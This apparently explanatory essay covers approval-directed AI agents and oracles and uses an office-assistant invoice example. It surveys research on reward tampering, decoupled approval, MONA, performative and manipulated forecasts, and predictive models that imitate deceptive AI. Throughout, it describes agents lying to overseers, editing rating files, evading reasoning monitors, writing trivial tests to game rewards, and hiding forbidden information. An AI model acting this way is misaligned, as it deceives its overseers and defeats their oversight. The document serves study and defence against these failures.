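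Some judgments have no argument behind them that a person could follow. Christiano imagines a machine telling a society of blind people that a picture shows a horse. They can't look at the picture to check the answer, but they can check the process by which the machine learned to give it. They can ask whether the machine gave the right answer on pictures labelled "horse", whether those labels were correct, and whether the new picture resembles the old ones.

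The owner could treat the faint pattern of fraud in the same way. Suppose the pattern matched 95 of 100 known forgeries and 2 of 1,000 genuine invoices, and one invoice in 1,000 is forged. Among 100,000 invoices, it would match about 95 forgeries and 200 genuine ones, so a matching invoice has roughly a one in three chance of being forged. She can decide to hold such an invoice without understanding the pattern. However, the known forgeries are those that somebody discovered, so this record doesn't show how well the pattern detects forgeries that nobody discovers.

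An overseer can also read the reasoning that a language model writes before it answers. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), its flagship model GPT-6 Astra is less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in this reasoning and, when testers told it to, could sometimes evade monitors that read the reasoning.

### When good plans have no explanation

All of this help comes from AI systems that might also mislead the overseer. In Arbital's *Challenges for safe AI from RL*, Christiano proposes having safer systems check the more dangerous ones. A checker could be less intelligent, have less time to think, or be limited to short, simple messages. An even safer system would check the checker, and so on until the last one is safe enough for a person to deal with directly.

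This works only if pointing out a flaw is easier than exploiting it. The checker can point out a flaw without working out the whole attack. For example, it can warn that anyone who controls a telephone line can fake a confirmation, even if it doesn't know how a thief would take over the line. Christiano finds this assumption very plausible, mainly because he has never come across an error that was harder to point out than to exploit.

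But the overseer also has to recognize that the warning is right. A checker rewarded for every plausible warning could produce twenty for each invoice, and she would need to know which ones matter. This is manageable if she can trace each warning to a fact she can check, such as the redirected line. It is much harder if the flaw depends on something she doesn't understand.

The 2021 report gives less reason for hope on this point than the earlier essays. Christiano and colleagues argue that even if AI assistants honestly help people learn as much as they can, people could still lack some of what an AI system knows. For example, training can produce a network that predicts how proteins fold, but a system that can also explain why they fold that way may cost far more to train. If developers can afford only the first kind, people will have accurate predictions from a system whose knowledge they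 don't share. By then, Christiano thought the most severe difficulties were those that remain even when the assistants work perfectly.

Christiano's earlier essay on the challenges describes a worst case in which the best plan and the process that produced it are both incomprehensible. Nobody can tell in advance whether the plan is safe, and no more understandable AI can make it safe. This happens when a system mixes prediction and planning so thoroughly that its reasoning contains no useful prediction except that the plan will turn out very well. Unfamiliar concepts alone wouldn't cause it, because people can check that a quantity predicts well without knowing what it means. Christiano thought the worst case unlikely but had no compelling argument against it.

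An overseer who doesn't understand a plan can give it a low rating. This does very little harm when the agent handles a firm's invoices, since holding a payment for a day is nearly always acceptable. It would do much more harm in a laboratory that uses an agent to design drugs, because the designs its chemists can't explain may be the ones they most need help finding.

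## Actions that change what the overseer will say

An overseer can protect herself by giving low ratings to plans she can't understand, but only if the agent can't change how she rates. An office assistant that writes to its overseer, the firm's owner, every day can change her ratings. For example, a message that calms her may lead her to rate the next payment higher than it deserves. Whether the agent has a reason to send such a message depends on exactly what it predicts when it looks for the action she rates highest.

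### Two ways to predict a rating

In the essay on online guarantees on Arbital, Christiano describes two rules for an agent whose actions can affect its ratings. Let f be the owner's rating function, which gives each possible action *a* a number from 0 to 1. Under a fixed-ratings rule, the agent predicts f once and takes the action with the highest value of

E[f(*a*)]

Under a follow-up rule, it predicts separately for each action what f will be if it takes that action. It then chooses the highest value of

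E[f(*a*) | the agent takes *a*]

Suppose the assistant has two options for the odd invoice. It can ask the owner, or it can pay after falsely telling her that it has checked the new account.

| Action | Fixed-ratings rule | Follow-up rule |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the owner | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Reassure the owner, then pay | 0.2 | 0.95 |

The owner would currently object to the lie, so the fixed-ratings rule gives it 0.2 and the agent asks instead. Lying gains the agent nothing under this rule because the lie doesn't affect the ratings used to evaluate it. Under the follow-up rule, the owner rates the payment after reading the message. She then believes the account is safe and gives the payment 0.95, so the agent lies to her. The agent needs no particular wish to deceive anyone, since changing her mind is one way to get a high rating and is often easier than doing good work.

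The fixed-ratings rule also ignores changes of mind that the owner would welcome. She might rate a switch to new accounting software 0.4 today, but 0.9 after using it for a week and seeing how much time it saves. The agent would use today's rating and keep the old software. It could still suggest a trial if she likes suggestions, but the rule counts the benefits of trying the software only as far as she can foresee them.

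The agent in *Approval directed agents* that learns from examples follows the fixed-ratings rule even if the owner enters her ratings long afterwards. Christiano contrasts it with AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal reward-maximizing agent, which would try to manipulate whoever enters the rewards. However, he notes that the agent's prediction depends on what it expects itself to do. Suppose it expects to send the reassuring message with probability *p*, and the reassured owner would still rate asking 0.7. The expected rating of reassuring her and paying is then

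0.2 × (1 − *p*) + 0.95 × *p* = 0.2 + 0.75*p*

This is more than 0.7 if *p* is above two thirds. Lying therefore has the highest expected rating for an agent that already expects to lie, although the rule gives it no reason to start. A designer can avoid this by asking about a hypothetical owner who gives her rating before the agent acts.

The online guarantee for the fixed-ratings rule covers any fixed sequence of situations and rating functions, while the one for the follow-up rule covers any fixed sequence of situations and mappings from actions to rating functions. Christiano expects fixed-ratings guarantees to be easier to achieve and more useful for controlling an AI. Under the follow-up rule, the owner's ratings depend on how the assistant behaved, so the agent may have to try each policy to evaluate it, including the manipulative ones.

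Even the easier guarantee doesn't rule out manipulation, because it measures the agent against the ratings the owner actually gave. If the assistant happens to reassure her every morning, and she then approves of every payment, an agent that pays forged invoices meets the guarantee.

### How training brings the incentive back

An agent programmed to follow the fixed-ratings rule can still manipulate the overseer if its oracle is trained on ratings given after the agent acts, because the oracle learns to predict those later ratings. If the owner rates the week's work on Friday, the log may show "reassured the owner, then paid" with a rating of 0.95, which she gave after the agent had reassured her. To learn how she would have rated the action beforehand, the oracle needs ratings from before the action or ratings of actions that the agent didn't take.

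Waiting longer to rate an action helps against some kinds of deception, and it also rewards the agent for controlling everything the owner will look at in the meantime. After six months, she will probably have heard from the real supplier, so a lie about the account earns a low rating. But if the assistant, which also keeps the books, records the lost money under repairs and answers the supplier's reminders itself, she may never find out.

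An agent might also alter the ratings themselves. If the assistant can edit the file that stores them, it can change a 0.2 to a 1 without influencing the owner.

An agent can learn actions that change what the overseer will say even if it doesn't plan. If an assistant once writes "all checked" by chance and gets a good rating, reinforcement learning makes the assistant slightly more likely to write that again. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a personal assistant trained on its user's satisfaction. Over time, the assistant may learn to turn her into someone who gives high ratings or whose wishes are easier to satisfy.

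### Rating one action and taking another

The simplest protection is to have the owner rate a description of each action before the agent carries it out. An action can't affect a rating she has already given, but she would have to rate every action in real time. Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind looked for a method that gives the same protection while letting her rate actions later.

In their method, decoupled approval, the agent picks two actions at each step. It draws both at random from its current policy π, which gives each action a probability, and it draws them independently. The agent carries out one of them, *a*, and the overseer rates the other, *k*. The agent then adjusts its parameters θ, the numbers that determine its policy:

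θ ← θ + α × (recorded rating of *k*) × ∇ log π(*k*)

α sets the size of the adjustment, and ∇ log π(*k*) is the direction that increases the probability of *k* fastest. When *k* = *a*, this is an ordinary policy gradient, a standard reinforcement learning method.

Suppose the assistant can either ask the owner, which she would rate 0.7, or pay the invoice and tamper with the ratings file, which she would rate 0.2. Tampering adds 0.75 to the next rating she enters. In ordinary training, asking earns 0.7 and tampering earns 0.2 + 0.75 = 0.95, so the assistant learns to tamper. The next table shows what happens with decoupled approval if the assistant takes each action half the time.

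| Action taken | Recorded rating if she rates asking | Recorded rating if she rates tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Ask | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Pay and tamper | 1.45 | 0.95 |
| Average | 1.075 | 0.575 |

Tampering raises both columns by the same amount. Asking still scores 0.5 higher, which equals the difference between the overseer's true ratings, so the agent learns to ask.

The proof generalizes this. Call the owner's true rating δ(*k*) and the amount added by tampering *c*. The average adjustment is proportional to

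E[δ(*k*) ∇ log π(*k*)] + E[*c*] × E[∇ log π(*k*)]

The second term splits into a product of two averages because *c* depends on the action taken, which is independent of the action rated. The second average is zero because the probabilities of all the actions must add up to 1, so raising one lowers the others. Only the true ratings remain, so on average the agent learns as if nobody had tampered. This works even if the overseer doesn't recognize the tampering.

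Decoupled approval relies on the assumption that tampering adds the same amount to the rating of every action. Uesato and colleagues consider this too strong for many real situations. It fails for what they call self-aggrandizing actions, which raise their own ratings in particular. The reassuring message is one, because it improves the owner's opinion of paying but not of asking. If the agent sends it with probability *p*, her average rating of reassuring and paying is again 0.2 + 0.75*p*. Decoupled approval then trains the agent to ask if *p* starts below two thirds, and to lie if it starts above. Uesato and colleagues similarly suspect that their method can work without the strict assumption if self-aggrandizing actions are rare enough, but they leave the proof to later work. If tampering overwrites every rating with a constant, no method can learn anything from the ratings.

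They also assume that the overseer knows enough about each action's long-term effects to rate it correctly. Decoupling makes correct ratings harder, because she has to judge many actions without seeing their results.

Drawing the two actions independently at each step isn't always enough either. Uesato and colleagues built a second version with Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of each action's rating and usually takes the action with the highest one. While the estimates favour tampering, the agent will probably both tamper and ask about tampering, so its questions about tampering tend to coincide with inflated ratings. The researchers correct for this by making larger adjustments for actions that the agent rarely asks about. In a test problem with two actions, the corrected version favoured the right action more than 80% of the time in 98 of 100 runs. The uncorrected version did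 so in 15 runs, and the version without decoupling did so in none.

The main experiments predate today's language-model agents and took place in a simulated 3D world where the agent collects apples. The world stores each rating as the distance between two blocks, which the agent can push or throw. In one task, the agent should gather small apples worth 1 point each, then stand on a sensor that unlocks a door to a large apple worth 10. A separately trained network served as the overseer and rated actions without regard to tampering.

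| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Q-learning, overseer rates the action taken | 26% | 9.5 |
| Q-learning, decoupled approval | 12% | 11.9 |
| Policy gradient, overseer rates the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Policy gradient, decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
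| Ordinary reinforcement learning with rewards that the agent can't alter | 6% | 14.8 |

The last agent had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so its 6% tampering rate is roughly the rate of accidents. Decoupled approval with a policy gradient had the same rate. These figures are averages of only two training runs, but the approval-trained agents' tampering rates varied by less than three percentage points between runs.

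The penalty failed even though the detector caught every episode with tampering when tested on an agent that hadn't trained against it. The agent that did train against it learned to move each block a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

Much of the improvement appeared even without decoupling. Like TAMER, all the agents trained on approval maximized only the rating of the current action. Those rated on the action they took still tampered when they came across a block on their way to an apple, but they didn't go looking for blocks. In another task, where the overseer had been trained to avoid tampering, the approval-trained agents tampered in only 1–3% of episodes with or without decoupling. Decoupling matters most when the agent comes across chances to tamper during its normal work, as an assistant does when it has to write to the person who rates it.

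### Reward for one step at a time

In *MONA* (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) made the restriction to one step their main safeguard. They distinguish a single-step reward hack, in which one bad action gets a high reward, from a multi-step hack, which takes at least two steps. For example, a reassuring message on Monday might prepare the owner to approve a bad payment on Tuesday.

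In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action gets credit for its own reward and for all the rewards that follow. Under MONA, the agent chooses the action with the highest value of

r_I + r_A

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the overseer's forecast of how much the action will help with the rest of the job. The agent can therefore learn to take useful preparatory steps, but only if the overseer expects them to be useful. Her forecast must not depend on what actually happens after the action.

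Suppose that on Monday the owner would rate a truthful warning about the new account 0.6 and an unsupported reassurance 0.4. On Tuesday, the assistant can get at most 0.6 after the warning, by holding the invoice, but it can get 0.95 after the reassurance, by paying it. The two-day totals are 1.2 for the warning and 1.35 for the dishonest reassurance, so ordinary training teaches the assistant to reassure her. Training with MONA uses only Monday's ratings for Monday's choice, so the assistant learns to warn her.

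Farquhar and colleagues express this as a theorem about incentives. An agent has an incentive to control something if its action can change that thing and thereby change a reward the agent is maximizing. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent has an incentive to control every later state and reward. Under MONA, it has an incentive to control only the immediate state, the immediate reward and the overseer's forecast, so it still has a reason to influence the forecast. MONA therefore removes the reward for preparing a later manipulation but not the reward for tampering with the rating of the current action, which decoupled approval removes.

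### Tests, loans and a camera

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings, and gave both methods the same rewards in the two that used language models. In the first, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. Another model scored the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent had learned to cheat. When asked to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, each with a list already in order, and then a program that returned its input unchanged. The agent trained with MONA wrote a program that sorted the list. It earned less reward during training but did better on separate tests that neither agent had seen.

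In the second setting, the model summarized a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan based on its summary. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the right answer every time and the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A right answer earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1 point, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The MONA agent scored about 0.4. The ordinary agent scored more, although a monitor found almost no mention of nationality in its summaries. The ordinary agent had learned to describe the same finances more harshly for English applicants than for Welsh ones. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, its performance fell sharply, while the MONA agent's stayed the same.

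The third setting, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid where an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera watches the hole and ends the game when it sees a box go in. But the agent gets a point for every box, so it can earn more by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing in both. Agents that looked far enough ahead learned to do this, while those trained with MONA pushed in a single box. An agent that already blocked the camera every time also stopped doing so after training with MONA.

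These settings were simple, and the researchers designed them to reward cheating. The programming model could already solve the problems, so they told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement. The reason MONA worked in the programming setting is also uncertain. Filan, host of the AXRP podcast, pointed out to David Lindner, one of the researchers, that trivial tests are still correct tests, so nothing in the stated reward discourages them. Lindner thought the model that scored the tests probably gave more thorough ones higher scores, although its instructions covered only correctness. The team hadn't tried rewarding correctness alone. He considers this a fair imitation of a human overseer, who would find ten identical tests odd. But MONA can only stop later rewards from outweighing the overseer's preference for the honest first step, so the overseer must already have at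 least a slight preference for it.

### Forecasts that let the outcome back in

The protection disappears if the overseer's forecast depends on results. Farquhar and colleagues had a separate, fixed model make the loan decision from each summary, and used the outcome as the approval for that summary. The agent soon learned to convey nationality through tone again, because tone influenced the other model's decision.

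They rank ways of producing the forecast by how much they depend on outcomes. The safest is for the overseer to ask whether the action would help her finish the job herself. This is very restrictive, so they expect she should often forecast the action's usefulness assuming the agent will carry on. She could get better forecasts from a prediction market, but traders might notice the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high reward without saying why. The method that depends most on outcomes is to let the agent finish and rate the first step by the result, which is ordinary reinforcement learning again.

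In 2020, the researcher Richard Ngo raised a related objection to this kind of training, which Filan put to Lindner. An overseer who forecasts an action's results may approve it because she doesn't understand what would cause them. For example, she might read the first paragraph of a book that an AI is writing, predict that the finished book will sell well, and approve, without realizing that it will sell because it is clever propaganda. Lindner agreed that an ideal agent could exploit this, but thought training was unlikely to find such a strategy, because each step would have to look good to the overseer on its own.

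Filan describes a narrower danger, which arises only when the overseer foresees the good result but not how the agent will achieve it. If she doesn't foresee the result, she won't reward the step towards it, and if she foresees the method, she will object. For instance, the assistant might set up another program to "reduce supplier complaints". The owner can predict that complaints will fall, and approve, without guessing that the program will delete them.

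### What MONA costs and leaves open

MONA does not prevent single-step hacks. For example, an agent can pass every test in one step by writing a program that lists the expected answers. Lindner says this sometimes happened in the experiments. A penalty on long programs discouraged it. Flattering the user is another single-step hack. Showing overseers the simulated consequences of an answer may reduce flattery, but Farquhar and colleagues warn that this kind of hindsight can bring back multi-step hacks.

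The length of a step therefore matters a great deal. If "handle this invoice" is one step, the assistant can reassure the owner and pay the invoice in that same step, and MONA offers no protection. But if every sentence is a step, the owner has to judge each one before its purpose is clear. Farquhar and colleagues recommend steps too short for the agent to do unacceptable harm in any one of them, but admit that this may be a severe limit for a very capable system.

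MONA keeps training from rewarding the early steps of a long hack for what they lead to later, but an agent may still carry out such a hack. It may stumble on a first step that looks good for other reasons, or it may have learned the habit before MONA training began.

As with other approval-directed agents, the overseer's understanding limits the agent's ability. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in the Go program AlphaGo's second game against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The move looked like a mistake to experts but turned out to be brilliant. Filan, who follows computer Go, doubts the example because the commentators seemed to understand the move after some thought. He finds some of Go programs' opening moves more convincing as examples, since people saw their point only about ten moves later.

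An agent trained with MONA can still do better than its overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a perfectly trained agent does at least as well as an expert if r_A measures how well the expert would do from the situation that the action leads to. Lindner expects a useful gain in practice, because he often recognizes a good research proposal that he wouldn't have thought of. Filan suggested measuring the gain by training a Go program on a strong amateur's judgments and seeing how far it surpasses the amateur. In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA until systems became more capable, because they thought developers could probably still detect and fix cheating by existing ones.

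*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) later reran the published grid experiment and confirmed the difference between MONA and ordinary training. It then replaced the ideal forecasts with approval from a trained classifier, a setup closer to an oracle trained on an overseer's ratings. Cheating didn't return in this pilot, but the agents were under-optimized. The result is only weak evidence that learned approval is safe, because an agent that hasn't learned to do the task well may not have learned to cheat either.

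## Incentives that lead the oracle to distort its answers

An agent trained for high ratings can learn to influence the person who gives them. An oracle trained for accuracy can have a similar incentive, because the agent uses its forecasts to choose an action, and that action determines which forecasts anyone can check. A false forecast may therefore lower the oracle's measured error.

### A forecast that nobody checks

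Suppose a customer owes the firm money. The office assistant can call him, which has a 60% chance of getting the money, or send a standard letter, which has a 5% chance. The oracle forecasts the chance of success for each action, and the assistant takes the one with the higher forecast. Developers train the oracle to minimize its squared error, (forecast − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the customer pays and 0 if he doesn't.

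An honest forecast of *p* has an expected loss of *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.24 for telephoning and 0.0475 for the letter.

| Forecast for telephoning | Forecast for the letter | Action taken | Oracle's expected loss | Chance of getting the money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 5% | Telephone | 0.24 | 60% |
| 4% | 5% | Letter | 0.0475 | 5% |
| 60% | 61% | Letter | 0.36 | 5% |

The oracle cuts its expected loss by about four fifths by giving telephoning a 4% chance. The error goes unnoticed because nobody telephones. Exaggerating the letter's chances also leads the assistant to send it, but this increases the oracle's loss when the customer doesn't reply. Training for accuracy therefore favours understating the chances of actions whose results are hard to predict.

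Squared error is a strictly proper scoring rule, so a forecaster gets the best expected score only by reporting its real probabilities, provided the forecast can't affect what happens. When the forecasts determine which action is taken, switching to another strictly proper rule doesn't help. Othman and Sandholm proved this in *Decision Rules and Decision Markets* (2010), as Hudson (2024) explains in *Joint Scoring Rules*, for a single forecaster whose client always takes the action with the best forecast. They showed that no symmetric scoring rule, meaning one that treats all outcomes alike instead of giving extra points for good ones, ensures that the client both takes the best action and gets an honest forecast for it.

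Prediction markets have the same weakness. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) describes a company that will invest in either solar or wind energy, depending on a market's final forecasts. The market gives solar a two-in-three chance of profit and wind a two-in-five chance. The last trader agrees about wind but thinks solar has only a one-in-three chance. If she only corrects the solar forecast, the company invests in wind, and she earns nothing because she didn't improve the wind forecast. If she also claims that wind has no chance, the company invests in solar, and she can expect to profit from her correction.

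Developers usually train an oracle on a log of past decisions. Training adjusts each forecast towards the recorded outcome and takes the choice of action as given, so it doesn't directly reward the oracle for steering that choice. Hudson lists four ways that steering could still arise. The oracle might search through possible answers for the one with the best expected score. Developers or customers might keep whichever of several oracles scored best. An oracle trained on historical records might generalize badly once its answers start to affect events. Finally, developers might create future systems by some method other than the gradual adjustments used today.

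The error can also persist without any incentive. If the oracle's initial estimate for telephoning is mistakenly 4%, the assistant never telephones, so the log never contains an outcome that would correct the estimate.

### Trying the actions that look worse

One remedy is to try every action occasionally. Chen and colleagues have the decision maker choose partly at random and divide the forecaster's score by the probability of the action taken. Suppose the assistant takes the action with the higher forecast 99% of the time and the other action 1% of the time. When it takes the less likely action, the oracle's loss is multiplied by 100. The small probability and the large weight cancel, so the oracle's expected loss is 0.24 + 0.0475 = 0.2875 whichever action it favours. If the oracle gives telephoning 4%, its expected loss now rises by 0.56², or about 0.31.

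Chen and colleagues compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. If any question might be marked, and those less likely to be marked count for more, students have no reason to neglect any of them. Chen and colleagues prove that a market can strictly reward honesty about every action only if every action has some chance of being taken. With a single forecaster, the same is true for almost all forecasts.

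So the decision maker sometimes has to take an action that looks terrible. An unnecessary letter does little harm, but paying a thief might ruin the firm. Making such actions rarer doesn't solve the problem. If the chance is one in a million, an office assistant that makes 200 decisions a day would take one about every 14 years, and that result would count a million times as much as an ordinary one. Hudson adds that people often can't commit to taking a sufficiently bad action at random.

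### Giving the oracle a share in the result

The oracle could instead earn more when the outcome is good. In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer study an expert who recommends an action and predicts its outcome, knowing the client will follow the recommendation. They show that the scoring rules that reward an honest recommendation amount to giving or selling the expert shares in the client's project.

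For the unpaid debt, one of these rules gives a forecast *m* the score

*my* − *m*²/2

where *y* is 1 if the customer pays and 0 if he doesn't. The oracle in effect buys *m* shares that each pay 1 on success, and the price rises with every fraction of a share it buys. It does best by buying until the price equals the real chance of success. An honest recommendation to telephone has an expected score of 0.18, while the letter earns at most 0.00125.

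Doubling this score gives *y* minus the squared error, so the repair adds one point for success to the original measure of accuracy. But the oracle now benefits when the customer pays, although it was meant to answer questions without pursuing results. If *y* is the owner's eventual rating, the oracle benefits from anything that raises her rating, including manipulation. Hudson also objects that someone has to specify how good each outcome is, and that the method can fail if an outcome changes what the client wants or her ability to report it honestly.

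The shares also limit what the client can learn. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that, apart from forecasts of evidence she observes privately, she can strictly reward honesty only about the recommended action's expected value. Suppose the best action has ten equally likely outcomes and a bad action has one certain outcome. Under a standard accuracy score, honest forecasts earn 0.1 for the best action and 1 for the bad one, so the expert recommends the bad one. Any reward for describing the spread of outcomes creates some incentive to recommend a worse action. The owner can therefore give the oracle a reason to report a payment's average value honestly, but not the chance of a very large loss.

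### Answers that nobody reads

A forecast can also make itself true. If an oracle predicts that a supplier will go bankrupt, the supplier's customers may cancel their orders and cause the bankruptcy. Researchers call this performative prediction. An oracle rewarded for being right could choose whichever prediction is easiest to bring about. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that someone who asks about risks instead wants a warning that proves false because it leads people to prevent the danger.

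Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose a counterfactual oracle, which earns a reward only for answers that nobody reads. With a small probability, an "erasure" hides the answer, and an automatic system later scores it against what happened. Otherwise, the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero before anyone reads its answer. The reward is

R = I × S(F, *o*)

where I is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise, F is the quantity in question, *o* is the answer and S is a proper scoring rule. The oracle does best by reporting what it expects to happen if nobody sees the answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke assume an extremely intelligent oracle that could talk its way out of confinement. Even this oracle would gain nothing from a manipulative answer, because an answer that earns a reward never reaches a reader. The automatic scoring system must itself be safe from tampering.

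One test of the design used 26 fictional companies. Each company made a fixed profit if nobody saw the oracle's forecast. If investors saw it, the profit was 70% of that amount plus 60% of the forecast. For a company with a fixed profit of 6, the oracle learned to predict 6, which was correct when the forecast was erased before anyone read it. When investors read the forecast, the profit rose to 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8. A forecast of 10.5 would have matched the resulting profit exactly. The oracle's error went to zero on hidden forecasts but not on published ones, because it was predicting what profits would be if nobody saw its forecasts.

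The design also needs a real test after each erasure. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. The answer is useful only if somebody tries the treatment when the answer stays hidden. The firm can score a hidden forecast about paying a strange invoice only by paying the invoice, which brings back the cost of random choice. The owner also cannot replace a hidden answer by asking a second oracle, because the first oracle would then predict a world in which she reads the second one's answer.

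*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a variant in which the erasures happen only in the system's planning model. Users then receive every answer, but the answers depend on how well the model represents a world where nobody reads them.

Predicting approval in advance avoids much of this trouble, because an owner can rate an action that nobody takes. On a random sample of decisions, she could rate both telephoning and sending the letter before seeing the oracle's forecasts or the assistant's choice. The designer could then score the oracle on both actions, and neither forecast could affect her ratings. Under Christiano's counterfactual oversight, the agent acts on the prediction even when the overseer reviews the decision, so the designer would have to make the agent wait for the owner's ratings in those cases. The ratings would still measure only her opinion, which may be wrong.

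Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, chooses from a short list of answers that people consider safe. Its reward must depend only on the current answer. Otherwise, it could earn more reward by giving a series of answers that are each harmless but dangerous together. Two oracles that each send a five-bit message have 32 possible answers each, but 1,024 possible combinations. An agent that writes emails through yes-or-no questions has this problem, since every answer can be safe while the finished email is not. A short list also doesn't prevent self-fulfilling answers, since the oracle may be able to make an unlikely answer true just by giving it.

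### Setting two oracles against each other

Hudson's remedy is to ask at least two oracles and score each by how much more accurate it is than the others. The scores always add up to zero. If the assistant switches to an action that is easier to predict, every oracle's accuracy improves by the same amount, so none of their scores change.

Suppose two oracles know the true chances for the unpaid debt, and the assistant believes the more favourable forecast for each action. If both are honest, the assistant telephones and both score zero. If only the first understates telephoning's chance as 4%, the assistant still believes the second oracle's 60%, and the first loses by 0.56², or about 0.31. If both give telephoning a 4% chance, the assistant sends the letter and both score zero, but either could then gain about 0.31 by switching to the truth. An oracle that exaggerates the letter's chance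 to 70% gets the assistant to send it, but then loses by 0.65², or about 0.42.

Hudson proves that in any equilibrium, where no oracle can gain by being the only one to change its forecasts, the assistant takes the best action and every oracle is honest about that action. The choice is still nearly optimal if the forecasts contain small errors. The theorem requires all the oracles to know the true probabilities. With exactly two oracles, averaging their forecasts also works for a client with ordinary preferences about risk. Hudson also shows that no other kind of symmetric scoring rule can achieve this, so such honesty is unlikely to arise by accident.

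Forecasts about actions that the agent doesn't take may still be somewhat wrong. The agent can get honest forecasts about more actions by choosing randomly among those it would be willing to take if it knew the truth. Unlike Chen and colleagues' method, this never requires the agent to take a catastrophic action.

Each action needs a detailed description, because any choice left open gives the oracles room to influence it. In Hudson's example, a professor asks only which restaurant to visit, and a forecast that she won't enjoy her meal might lead her to order something cheap. "Telephone the customer" similarly leaves open what to say. The agent can add the details in stages by repeatedly dividing the possible actions in half, and Hudson proves that this doesn't weaken the incentive for honesty.

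Hudson tested the method in a small simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes. A randomly generated neural network set the true probabilities, and a simulated client usually chose actions with high expected value. The training deliberately rewarded each model for the effect of its forecasts on the client's choice. Without zero-sum training, the model became very accurate about the actions the client took, while its accuracy across all actions rose and then fell sharply. The client's results stopped improving at about that point, whereas they kept improving with zero-sum training.

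In a second experiment, Hudson started with models that had already learned to steer the client. Competition between two different predictions from the same model removed this behavior faster and more completely than ending the reward for steering. Competition against an identical copy worked about as well as ending the reward. Hudson suspects that different predictions led the client to try a wider range of actions.

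The assumption that the oracles share the same knowledge matters a great deal outside the simulation. Oesterheld and Conitzer study experts with different private information and conclude that, in general, none of them can be allowed to profit when the client's project fails. Hudson's oracles can profit from a failure if they forecast it better than their rivals. The results are compatible because Hudson assumes that all the oracles know the same things. Two copies of one model nearly meet this assumption, and they performed well in the simulation even when their predictions differed. An oracle trained on bank records and another trained on the owner's emails would know very different things.

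### Goals that the score does not mention

These remedies assume that an oracle cares only about its score. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) considers an expert who has a stake in the client's decision. For instance, a consultant who will get the building contract has a reason to recommend building. Boutilier proposes compensating the expert for what he loses under each decision. If the contract is worth £50,000 to him, the client pays him £50,000 if she decides not to build, so he no longer cares which she chooses and an ordinary accuracy score works again. This requires knowing what the expert wants, and developers might not know that a trained oracle has goals at all.

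Christiano's remedy for goals inside the predictor was to make its internal steps approval-directed as well. An agent that simply maximizes its ratings will look for actions that the overseer mistakenly rates too highly. In *Approval directed agents*, Christiano expected that using approved internal steps would also prevent this, because the overseer wouldn't approve of a search for her mistakes.

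He also described a way of building AI for which this remedy would fail. Developers might search through many possible agents, testing only how they behave and learning little about how they work. Because this gives developers only crude control over the result, they might end up with an agent that pursues high ratings as a goal, or one that gets high ratings in tests and behaves differently elsewhere. In 2014, Christiano thought people were unlikely to build a whole agent this way but might build components like this. Training a large neural network is much like this search, since developers adjust millions or billions of numbers based on the network's outputs without choosing how it produces those outputs.

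Agents that an oracle models could also distort its answers to serve their own goals. Christiano has argued that this might happen when a powerful predictor's hypotheses contain such agents, and Xu's post on the Solomonoff prior develops the worry. The agents would have a reason to make their hypothesis fit every ordinary observation, so that the predictor kept giving it weight, until a question came up whose answer mattered to them. A long record of accurate forecasts would not distinguish this hypothesis from one that would continue to predict accurately.

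*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) describes a version of this problem that applies more directly to language models. It treats a language model as a predictor of what a "camera" would show, the camera being the process that collects text from the world. The model infers from a prompt what sort of world would contain that text. If an AI system with harmful aims is a likely author of the text that follows, an accurate predictor will imitate that system. For example, if the assistant asks for the fraud report that the world's best investigator will write in 2040, the model may infer that this investigator is an AI and write what such an AI would write, whether or not it is trustworthy.

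The prompt also establishes only what the text says, not whether it is true. "The owner studied the file for three hours and gave this payment a rating of" could come from an honest record, a training exercise or a forged email. Hubinger and colleagues recommend designing prompts so that a human author is by far the most likely source. This favours asking about the owner at her desk this week rather than a much wiser owner in the future.

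They are fairly hopeful that a predictor can be trained without acquiring a different aim. They believe this is easier for predictive models than for any other kind of system, because predicting well is such a simple objective. They assume the predictor makes each output the best available prediction, instead of choosing early outputs to make later ones easier. But they also say a language model might instead be something else, such as a collection of rules of thumb or a deceptive agent that seeks power. They are also unsure how well their account fits models trained further on human ratings, which include most AI assistants.

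### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio and colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts the world without acting in it. They argue that dangerous agency requires intelligence, goals and ways of affecting the world. The Scientist AI would be intelligent but have no goals and very limited ways of affecting the world. They acknowledge that agentic behaviour might still arise in several subtle ways.

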